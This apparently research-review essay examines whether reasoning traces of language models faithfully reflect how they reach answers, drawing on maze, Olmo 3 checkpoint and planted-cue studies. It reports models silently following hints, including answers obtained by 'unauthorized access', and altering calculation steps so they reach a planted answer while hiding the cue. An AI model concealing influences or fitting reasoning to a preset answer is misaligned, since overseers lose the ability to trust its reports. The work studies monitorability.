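One result from the mazes comes closer to measuring faithfulness. In 8% of the responses from the model trained on correct Wilson traces, the trace obeyed the rules of A* but the path didn't match it. That is about one in six of the traces that obeyed the rules. Stechly and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but the model may have tried to copy the path from the trace and made a mistake, since the traces are very long. Editing a trained model's trace, as in the arithmetic experiments, would directly test whether its path depends on the trace.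 Swapping traces in the training data can't replace this test, because it produces a different model.

### From mazes to large language models

Kambhampati and colleagues apply these findings to large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose full traces are public. If irrelevant traces can raise accuracy, and training rewards only the answer, then a readable trace need not describe how the model reached its answer. Phrases such as "aha" or "wait a minute" may simply imitate human writing in the training data. The link between a trace's meaning and the answer may be "spurious rather than causal".

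They also object to treating a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a maze model that solved 80% of new Wilson mazes but only 5 of 100 grids with no walls. On some of these easy grids, it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Trace length tracked the length of the real A* search only on mazes similar to those in training.

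Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that depending on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings is unwise, and they recommend checking the answers instead. They add that traces can mislead users. In one of their studies, participants who saw a trace were more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. Their stated position is more cautious than their paper's title, in which they call for an end to "anthropomorphizing" such text. They hold that traces can, but need not, have a meaning people can interpret.

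### Words that already have a meaning

The maze models had no exposure to the word "close" before training, and in the swapped data the word was never related to the maze in the question. A pretrained language model already uses such words roughly as people do, and training on irrelevant traces would have to undo that.

Stechly and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on A* traces written in English. Without traces, it solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes and 78% of depth-first mazes. With swapped traces, it solved 98% and 77%, so irrelevant traces no longer helped. With correct traces, it solved 100% and 99%, and every correct path on these mazes had a valid trace. In the caves, training without traces worked best (62%, against 53% with correct traces and 38% with swapped traces).

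The researchers say these preliminary results suggest that their findings can generalize, because the swapped model did far better than the model before fine-tuning, which solved about 1% of Wilson mazes. But that comparison mostly shows the value of training on correct paths. They also note that Qwen may have been trained on maze problems before and only needed to learn the answer format. The comparison with fine-tuning on paths alone favours the objection. Pretraining may not fully explain the results, since this model is also about twenty times larger than the others.

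Other work with pretrained models points in the same direction. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models altered traces for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The models still found 62% to 90% of the answers when the words in the traces were shuffled, but less than 3% when the words were replaced with random ones. A model without instruction tuning handled shuffled words equally well, so this ability probably comes from pretraining. The answers depended on which words were in the trace but hardly on their order, so the models were not following an argument step by step. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuning on explanations made of random words gave better results than fine-tuning without explanations, but coherent explanations were consistently better still.

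*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written traces with wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on correct traces written by people. But many of the model-written traces contain correct steps, so they are very different from the trace of a search through another maze.

Even in a pretrained model, some words in a trace don't play their ordinary role. In one stage of training for Olmo-3-7B, 83% of the artificial traces began with "Okay". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an edit to the training data that raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 6% to 17% when the prompt said "Think duck duck goose". The model trained on the edited data scored 15% with "Think step by step". A phrase can therefore trigger useful reasoning just because of where it appears in the training data, which supports Kambhampati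 and colleagues' claim about "aha".

The researchers' weaker claim therefore still holds that a fluent trace followed by a correct answer isn't enough to show that the trace led to the answer, and that training that rewards only answers doesn't guarantee that it did. The maze results don't support the stronger suggestion that any meaning in a language model's trace is probably a coincidence, because they come from models that had no chance to learn what the words meant. The advantage of irrelevant traces also disappeared in the one pretrained model on which the researchers repeated the maze experiment.

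## Explanations imitated from text and from post-training data

Much pretraining text explains answers that its authors already knew. A textbook author knows the solution before writing the worked example, and a manager may choose a candidate before writing down the reasons. According to the imitation hypothesis, a model that learns to write like these authors also learns to justify answers instead of working them out.

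### What the hypothesis requires

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that published solutions to hard problems leave out most of the search that led to them. For simple problems, such as school algebra, a textbook solution does follow the steps a solver would take. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that written solutions often present conclusions before the supporting steps.

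But a model learns only from the text, not from how the author came to write it. Someone who has seen the answer to the triangle problem, 30, can subtract 5 and 12 from it to get 13, then write out Pythagoras' theorem as if that were how they found the 13. The resulting trace may be word for word the same as an honest one, in which case training on it has the same effect. The hypothesis therefore requires that post-hoc writing leave marks in the text, such as missing dead ends or too much confidence, and that learning those marks change how a model reaches its answers.

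The best test would train two models on the same questions and answers, one with traces written before the answer was known and one with traces written afterwards. It would then plant cues in the prompts and edit the traces of both models. None of the studies below does all of this. Barez and colleagues review cue experiments on finished models, which show that traces omit cues but not where the models learned to omit them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests a pretrained model, among others, for rationalization on ordinary questions. This is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations in the training text.

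### Four stages of one model

Another approach is to test the same model at several stages of training. This is possible with Olmo 3 because its developers released checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and datasets for each stage of post-training, and described them in *Olmo 3* (2025). In July 2026, Arav Dhoot published a study of four Olmo 3 checkpoints as part of a research fellowship.

Dhoot took 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. He kept only questions that the pretrained model answered correctly at least twice in four attempts. He added a block of metadata to the prompt that gave a wrong letter as the answer and a success rate of 0.73, and ran every checkpoint 20 times on each question. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the traces. The follow rate is the share of runs that end in the answer given in the metadata.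 Concealment is the share of those runs whose trace hides the metadata's influence, so it is roughly the opposite of a verbalization rate.

| Checkpoint | Follow rate | Concealment among followers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 1 in 10 | Highest of the four |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Nearly double, the highest of the four | 43%, the lowest of the four |
| After preference tuning | Slightly lower | Above 50% |
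| After outcome reinforcement learning | Lowest of the four | About the same as after preference tuning |

The pretrained model was trained on the most unedited human writing and conceals the most, but this is weaker evidence for the imitation hypothesis than it seems, because almost all of the concealment comes from badly formed output. In 85% of the concealing runs, the model wrote tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, and never engaged with the metadata. In another 6%, it gave the planted letter without any reasoning trace.

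In the remaining 9% of runs that followed the hint, the model gave its answer first and wrote the "reasoning" afterwards, as many human authors do. Only about 200 of the 2,000 runs followed the hint, so fewer than 20 showed this pattern.

Some runs that gave the hinted answer may not have used the hint. If the pretrained model gets a quarter of the questions wrong without a hint and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong options, it will choose the planted letter about 3% of the time anyway. In such a run, the trace is not unfaithful for leaving out the hint. This matters most when the follow rate is low.

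### Why concealment fell and then rose

Supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the formatting problems, so some of the fall to 43% comes from traces that the judge could now assess. The traces also became more open about the hint. In 49% of cases, the fine-tuned model derived the right answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and then gave the metadata's answer instead. In 28%, it concealed the hint with vague phrases such as "it's usually X".

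The fine-tuning data may explain this openness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reasoning branch of Olmo 3 learned from the outputs of two teacher models. If those outputs mentioned whatever the teachers detected in a prompt, the student model would learn to do the same. Imitation would then have made the traces more complete, whereas the hypothesis predicts that imitating human explanations makes them less complete. Dhoot did not examine the fine-tuning data, so this is a conjecture.

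After preference tuning, the model no longer expressed doubt openly. In 42% of cases, it silently changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered some other step so that the calculation reached the planted option. In 63%, it redefined a variable or adopted an unusual assumption that made the planted option correct. (The categories overlap.) The model probably changed because the preference data favour responses that appear to derive the answer, which look better than ones that admit to copying an answer key. Nobody has checked this explanation against the preference pairs.

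Outcome reinforcement learning had little effect on concealment. When the final model followed the hint, it often cited the success rate in the metadata instead of the planted answer, and presented its choice as an inference from the task information. A reader can tell from this that the metadata mattered, but not which part.

Dhoot also had each model answer immediately, without a trace. Writing a trace reduced the measured unfaithful behaviour by 8 to 13 percentage points at three stages and increased it by 2 points after preference tuning. Since an immediate answer has no trace that could be unfaithful, this measure presumably reflects how often the model followed the hint. The 2-point increase isn't statistically significant, so it only weakly supports Dhoot's claim that the preference-tuned model reasons its way towards the hint. It does suggest that writing a trace no longer made the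 model less likely to follow the hint.

The study, which Dhoot calls a proof of concept, covers one model family and one simple type of hint. It relies on language models to judge concealment and to estimate how common each pattern was. A smaller test on 60 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed a similar trajectory with more uncertainty. The reported follow rates are also hard to reconcile with Dhoot's description of both declines after fine-tuning as marginal, because together they would have to take the rate from nearly 20% to below the pretrained model's 10%.

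The comparison with the pretrained model is the least reliable. This model needed a special prompt that presented worked solutions to exam questions, so the format changed along with the stage of training. It had also been trained on more than ordinary human text, since the data used late in Olmo 3's pretraining already included instructions and reasoning traces (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*).

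Mayne and colleagues tested Olmo 3 checkpoints too, and found that explanations became more faithful during post-training. In their method, a model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

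(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This score rose through post-training in both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, though it dipped when the non-reasoning branch received its own fine-tuning. The largest reasoning model reached its best score, 34.3%, after extended reinforcement learning. These prompts contained no planted answer, so the results don't contradict Dhoot's. A model can accurately describe how it weighs age and blood pressure and still not mention an answer key. But the results do count against any general claim that preference tuning makes explanations less faithful.

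### Traces written with the answer in view

Some developers create post-hoc explanations deliberately, because they have many questions with good answers but few with recorded reasoning. *REL* (2024) prompts a model to rewrite a human solution with its "full working out", including brainstorming and strategies that fail, and suggests phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right because...". A trace made this way can express many doubts about a solution the model was given at the start.

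In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly a visible answer shapes such traces. They took 10,000 questions that people had put to chatbots and had a strong model write a response to each. They then asked a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to produce the reasoning that would lead to each response, and measured three kinds of "anchoring" to the answer.

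- Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the trace, leaving out words already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace. With *H* for that uncertainty (entropy), *Q* for the question, *A* for the answer and *R* for the trace so far, it is the average of *H*(next token | *Q*, *R*) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R*). The researchers sampled it at five points in each trace.
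- Probabilistic anchoring is the fraction of the model's uncertainty about the answer that disappears once it has read the whole trace.

The researchers compared four ways of writing the traces. The scores below are scaled so that traces written without seeing the answer score 0 and the median of the four methods is 50.

| Instruction to the model that sees the answer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
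|---|---|---|---|
| Write the reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first, then the reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to. The increase is not very robust. On Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the instruction, and an earlier measure showed almost no difference after recalibration. It is safer to conclude that the instruction does not remove the answer's influence.

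The outline method worked better. The model first lists steps such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack", and briefly describes each without actual values ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the trace from this outline. The share of traces that scored below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38% to 55%, and from 38% to 51% on Qwen3-8B.

Peng and colleagues label these low-scoring traces "authentic reasoning", which is too strong. The cut-off of 50 comes from the methods being compared, and the model could still see the answer while writing both the outline and the trace. Low probabilistic anchoring isn't always desirable either, because a good derivation should make its answer easy to predict. Jia and colleagues treat this property as completeness. The measures show how much a trace differs from one written without the answer, which is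 useful for choosing training data, but they don't show whether a model trained on the traces will be faithful.

### What the trained models learn

Peng and colleagues next fine-tuned several models on reverse-generated traces for 100,000 questions. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before this training and 33.3% afterwards. It solved 35.0% when the traces were written with an instruction to hide the answer, and 40.0% when they were written with outlines. It solved 44.2% when the researchers also trained the model that writes the traces to use outlines.

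The researchers attribute the collapse to a confident, linear style that only works when the answer is already known. But the training questions contained little competition-level mathematics, and fine-tuning on such questions could hurt AIME scores whoever wrote the traces. A smaller comparison on general chat questions did include ordinary forward reasoning. Models trained on it scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for plain reverse-generated traces and 48.2 for traces with outlines. Seeing the answer while writing the traces therefore did little harm on those tasks.

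Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, make the missing comparison for mathematics. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, write traces with and without a full solution in the prompt, then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

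| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Traces written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Traces written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

This is strong evidence that traces with correct steps and answers can still be harmful training data. It also identifies a lack of expressed uncertainty as a possible sign of post-hoc writing. On 100 difficult problems, traces written without the solution contained an average of 182.5 expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", while traces written with the solution contained 8.8. Kim and colleagues argue that the trained model imitates unfounded confidence and so no longer routinely catches its mistakes.

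The traces also differed in length, at about 12,000 tokens without the solution and 2,000 with it, so the model may have learned to stop too early. The full solution included an earlier reasoning trace, which the model could condense when writing a new one. When Kim and colleagues showed it only the final write-up, the new traces were almost as long and hesitant as unguided ones, with 12,036 tokens and 159.8 expressions of uncertainty. This condition is closest to a student reading a textbook solution, and it had the smallest effect on style, so knowing a solution doesn't by itself produce a short, overconfident trace.

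A control experiment by Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, casts further doubt on the idea that access to the answer is the whole explanation. In the training method they studied, a student model writes its own response and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, assigns to each next token. The teacher normally sees the correct solution. Ichihara and colleagues instead showed it the solution to a different problem and told it that this solution was not a hint.

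An unrelated solution worked about as well as the right one, or better. Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, rose from 28.5% to 45.0% on AIME 2024 when the teacher saw the right solution, and to 55.8% when it saw an unrelated one. But Qwen3-4B ended up slightly worse than before training when its teacher saw only the final answer. Much of what a student picks up from a teacher with a solution in its prompt must therefore come from how a worked solution changes the teacher's behaviour. The students whose teachers saw worked solutions improved while Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned model got worse, but the training methods and starting models differed.

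All of these experiments measure accuracy, and none plants a cue or edits a trace after training. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its models judge how persuasive an image is and explain their judgment. Training on a teacher model's explanations gave the best scores for grounding in the image and for consistency between explanation and decision. But models without this training still scored highest on how sensitive the decision is to the explanation, the measure closest to causal dependence. One would expect this result if imitation teaches models to write convincing explanations faster than it teaches them to use those explanations, but it comes from a single task.

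### Random errors and fitted steps

People who rationalize an answer make errors that support it, whereas the arithmetic generator's errors are random. Someone who wants to justify the answer 40 to the question 2 × 9 − 19 will write 59 − 19 → 40. The subtraction is correct, so only a reader who checks the multiplication will notice that the 59 has no basis in the question.

Training on random errors encouraged the small transformers to ignore the written step, so this kind of noise mainly weakens the answer's causal dependence on the step. Fitted steps always agree with the answer, so training on them doesn't encourage this. Rationalization mainly damages completeness instead. A model trained on fitted steps could pass the editing test, answering 41 when someone changes the 59 to 60, while its trace leaves out the reason for choosing 59.

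Fitted steps may also weaken the answer's causal dependence on the written reasoning. To write 59, the model must already have found 40 somewhere, such as in a hint, and it could then copy 40 directly into the answer. The altered constants and dropped minus signs in Dhoot's preference-tuned model look much more like fitted steps than random errors.

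## Experiments that plant a cue in the prompt

A reader usually can't tell from a trace alone whether it leaves out the real reason for an answer. Experimenters therefore supply a reason themselves by adding a hint, called a planted cue, to the prompt. They then check whether the model follows the cue and whether the trace mentions it. This tests the trace's completeness without access to the model's internal states.

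### How the test works

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. The experimenter then asks the same question with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose. If the model now answers C, the cue is the likely cause, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor.

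The verbalization rate is

(switches to the cued option whose trace mentions the cue) / (all switches to the cued option)

Suppose the experimenter asks 200 questions with four options each. With the cue, 150 answers stay the same, 40 switch to the cued option and 10 switch to some other option. If 10 of the 40 traces mention the cue, the verbalization rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 160 traces, even if some of them mention the cue.

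Some of the 40 switches may be accidental, since models usually choose their words partly at random. The 10 switches to other options give a rough idea of how many. They are spread over two options, about five each, so about five answers would probably have switched to the cued option without the cue. Excluding those five raises the rate to 10 out of 35, or 29%.

### From reordered options to reasoning models

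Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one of their tests, which Barez and colleagues describe, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the question being tested. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces contained no mention of the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong option.

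*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models. It used six kinds of cue, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the wording of four common cues. The first is the professor's opinion, and the second is a block of metadata that lists the answer as C, with a success rate of 89%. The third is grading code that accepts any response containing C. The last is a message saying that the model has gained unauthorized access to the system, that the answer is C, and that the model may decide whether to use this information. On the group of cues that included unauthorized access,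 Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%.

Traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require a written trace. More outcome reinforcement learning increased the share of traces that mentioned the cue, but only up to a plateau.

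### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and again with each of six cues, which always pointed to a wrong option. Five of the cues were sentences or tags added to the prompt, and these produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated 69.7% of the traces from those switches faithful. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

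DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge applied a broader standard. Another likely reason is that Chen and colleagues also used correct cues. A wrong cue conflicts with the model's reasoning and gives it something to discuss, while the model may not mention a correct one. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

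The choice of judge mattered as much as the choice of cue. Young also checked traces in two stages, first searching for phrases associated with the cue and then sending only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Switches | Faithful according to Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to the two-stage check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
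| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Expected answer of the grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Sonnet had to decide whether the trace relied on the cue to reach its answer, while the two-stage check required only a single matching phrase. The professor appears in nearly all the relevant traces, but Sonnet found that only about half of them relied on his opinion. A monitor reading the rest would still learn that the cue was there. The definition above requires only a mention, so the higher figure is closer to the verbalization rate.

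The table doesn't support Young's conclusions that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking and that relative rankings are stable across the two methods. The professor cue has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Among the models, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to Sonnet and first according to the two-stage check. The panel also saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace (very roughly 1,000 tokens), while the models' median trace lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. If Sonnet's input had the same limit, it would have missed any mention that came later.

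The sixth cue is an accidental control. Young moved the wrong target option to position A, but a model that sees one question at a time can't detect that the target is always there. Still, 186 of the 5,976 answers switched to it. If chance switches were as common with the other cues, up to 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table might have been unrelated to the cue. Sonnet's rate for that row would then be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The correction is much smaller for cues that caused thousands of switches.

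A model with a high verbalization rate can still switch silently in many runs if it follows cues often. Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6% of the cues and Seed-1.6-Flash 22.4%. By Sonnet's ratings, both switched without acknowledging the cue in about 14% of all cued runs (0.446 × 0.317 for Qwen and 0.224 × 0.603 for Seed), although Qwen's faithfulness score is much higher.

Someone who reads only the final response learns far less than someone who reads the trace. A keyword search found cue-related words in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this gap systematic suppression. But the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, so a response without an explanation does not necessarily indicate concealment.

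### Cues in documents and tools

Models working as agents also encounter cues in emails, notes and other material they retrieve. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue indicating whether the user is liberal or conservative appears in either the user's message or a tool's output. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model must infer the preference.

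The researchers required the trace to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool output than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The first difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The researchers also told the models that someone would monitor their reasoning. To judge the effect, they instead measured the share of all cued responses that followed the preference without stating the decision. The gap in this share between tool outputs and user messages changed by at most 7 percentage points in any model.

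In this test, an answer that matches the cue without acknowledging it wasn't necessarily influenced by it. Gema and colleagues had the cue favor each side of an issue equally often, so a model that ignored the cue and took one of the two sides would match it about half the time. Answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, which removes views it already held. But a long email thread could prompt a model to take a position without determining which one, so some of the matches may be coincidences.

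Anthropic has stated that its recent models rarely show the subtle misbehaviour that Chen and colleagues' evaluation relied on, which makes the results on these models hard to interpret. For example, if only four answers switch, a single trace moves the verbalization rate by 25 percentage points. In other tests, however, Claude models still followed hints, although less often when the hint was wrong.

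Developers also use their own measures of faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal scores still show unfaithful thinking, with some improvement in more powerful models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's traces are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Because these measures differ, the results don't show which company's models are more faithful.

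### Does silence mean rationalization?

Anthropic concluded from the results of Chen and colleagues that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". Barez and colleagues similarly treat the traces' failure to mention the cues as evidence that traces often rationalize an answer and omit its true causes. One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. This is a clear case of a fitted step, but the trace's failure to mention the hint would not have been enough to show it.

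Zaman and Srivastava accept that traces leave out cues but deny that the omission makes the traces rationalizations. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the switched answers came without a mention of the cue. They then applied other tests to the traces that didn't mention the cue.

One test replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% in one setting with a larger model. Another test trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Both tests measure whether the answer causally depends on the trace, so the results don't contradict the claim that traces are incomplete.

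Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* cue-following traces mentions the cue. If *n* samples follow the cue and *c* of them mention it, this chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With the professor cue, gemma-3-4b reached almost 90% at *k* = 16. The researchers infer that the model's traces are often incomplete rather than unfaithful.

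But even if each trace has only a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck alone can't explain the increase, because there was almost none for the metadata cue. A much lower chance per trace would also explain that result, though. And a monitor has to judge the trace of the response the model actually gave, so mentions in 15 other samples are of little help.

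Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let *p*(prompt, trace) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer after a certain prompt and trace. The two effects are

direct effect = *p*(cued prompt, plain trace) − *p*(plain prompt, plain trace)

indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, cued trace) − *p*(plain prompt, plain trace)

The "plain" trace comes from the run without a cue, and the "cued" trace from the run with one. Suppose the plain prompt and trace give option C a probability of 10%. If adding only the professor's sentence raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If replacing only the plain trace with the cued one raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

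With the professor cue, the three small models showed an indirect effect on every task, so the traces carried some of the cue's influence without ever mentioning the professor. But a trace written only to defend C would also make C more likely when inserted into another prompt, so this result doesn't rule out rationalization.

In the small models, the metadata cue mainly affected the answer directly, while a cue that marked the correct options with black squares worked mainly through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata gives the answer away and so encourages rationalization, while a subtler cue influences reasoning that the model then uses. If so, neither side's explanation in the dispute fits every trace that doesn't mention the cue.

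Compared with human labels, the automatic judge in these experiments found only 31% of the mentions of the cue, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The missed and false mentions largely cancel out in the overall rate, but the individual labels are unreliable. The researchers repeated the first two tests on traces that contained no cue-related words and reached the same conclusions.

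### Many small nudges

According to the nudged-reasoning account, a cue slightly changes many of the choices a model makes while writing its trace. The model might be a little more likely to recall a fact that favours C, or less likely to question a sentence that supports it.

A cue that slightly biases each step of a trace can have a large effect on the answer. Suppose a trace has 21 points at which the model writes something in favour of either the correct answer or C, and the model then gives the answer with more support. If each point favours C with a probability of 40%, the model answers C about 17% of the time. If a cue raises that probability to 50%, the model answers C half the time. No single sentence would look suspicious, because each could easily have appeared without the cue.

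An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 supports this account. Researchers collected traces from 30 questions on which the model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the suggestion, let the model continue, and repeated this 100 times for each cut-off point. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, which shows that the suggestion's influence had built up over the course of the trace.

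A model that had settled on C at the start and then argued for it sentence by sentence could produce the same gradual rise, because a longer argument is usually more persuasive. To tell the two apart, one could keep the cue in the prompt, interrupt the trace at different points and ask for an immediate answer. A committed model should answer C from the beginning, while a nudged one should move towards it gradually. The direct effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured also suggests that the cue doesn't act only by nudging the trace, since it can change the answer while the trace stays the same.

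*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a related method to find out which reasoning steps matter. Its cue is an expert's opinion that the narrator of a moral anecdote was not in the wrong. At each step of the trace, the researchers let Qwen3-1.7B finish the response 50 times to estimate how the step changes the likely answer. Comparing these estimates with and without the cue could show whether the cue's influence is spread over many steps or concentrated in a few.

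If nudging is common, reading the trace carefully won't reliably reveal it. In informal tests, other models failed to find the flaw in nudged traces, and even frontier models that could easily answer the question often accepted the argument. The cued traces did contain fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". Kim and colleagues found a much larger drop in such words in traces written with a full solution in view. A classifier using only word frequencies told cued from uncued traces with 65% to 75% accuracy, which is better than chance but too low to judge a single trace.

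### Why a model might not mention the cue

An innocent explanation for why models don't mention a cue is that doing so rarely helps to solve the problem. Training that rewards correct answers encourages a model to write down intermediate results and useful facts, but not to repeat that a professor prefers C. Mentioning the cue might help when the model is about to change its answer, and reasoning models do sometimes write things like "Wait, the professor suggested B".

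Models may leave a cue out of a working trace because mentioning it doesn't help solve the problem, but that can't be the whole reason, since they also leave it out when asked to explain their answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that a cue attributed to an outside judge, such as a domain expert, raised the rate of a particular wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the researchers asked the models in a separate turn to explain their answers, three of the four credited the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Perhaps the models could not identify the cause, or perhaps they had learned that an explanation should give reasons from the subject itself, as most explanations written by people do.

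The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects more broadly that people don't list every influence on their decisions either. It also argues that many experiments test only whether an answer depends on the trace alone, which is a stricter condition than most readers need. In an edit, the essay concedes that its description of the study by Turpin and colleagues was "incorrect/confused". The mistake matters because planted-cue experiments primarily test whether a trace is complete, so a model biased by the cue may write a different trace, derive its answer from it, and still fail.

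The comparison with people is reasonable for the many small influences on a decision, such as word choice or the order of the options. It is less convincing for a planted cue, which is often a single sentence that changed the answer and would take only a few words to mention.

Incomplete traces can still be informative. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from every model in their main comparison helped a second model predict the first model's behaviour, and that the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. They reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces. This supports reading traces to learn how a model usually decides. It gives less support for relying on them to catch one improper influence on one answer, because a trace may leave out that influence and describe everything else correctly.

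### Planted cues and the arithmetic shortcut

In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic task, a multiplier such as zero is the counterpart of a planted cue, but it is part of the problem. Someone who sees (7 − 3) × 0 can skip the subtraction and still reason correctly, and the rule is as reliable in testing as in training. In the planted-cue experiments, by contrast, a professor's opinion is not part of the chemistry problem and is often wrong.

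Language models may still have learned to follow experts because experts in their training text are presumably right more often than not. The experimenter then makes this generally useful signal misleading. To reproduce this, an arithmetic task would need a cue that usually predicts the answer in training but points to a wrong one in testing. The multipliers never change in this way between training and testing.

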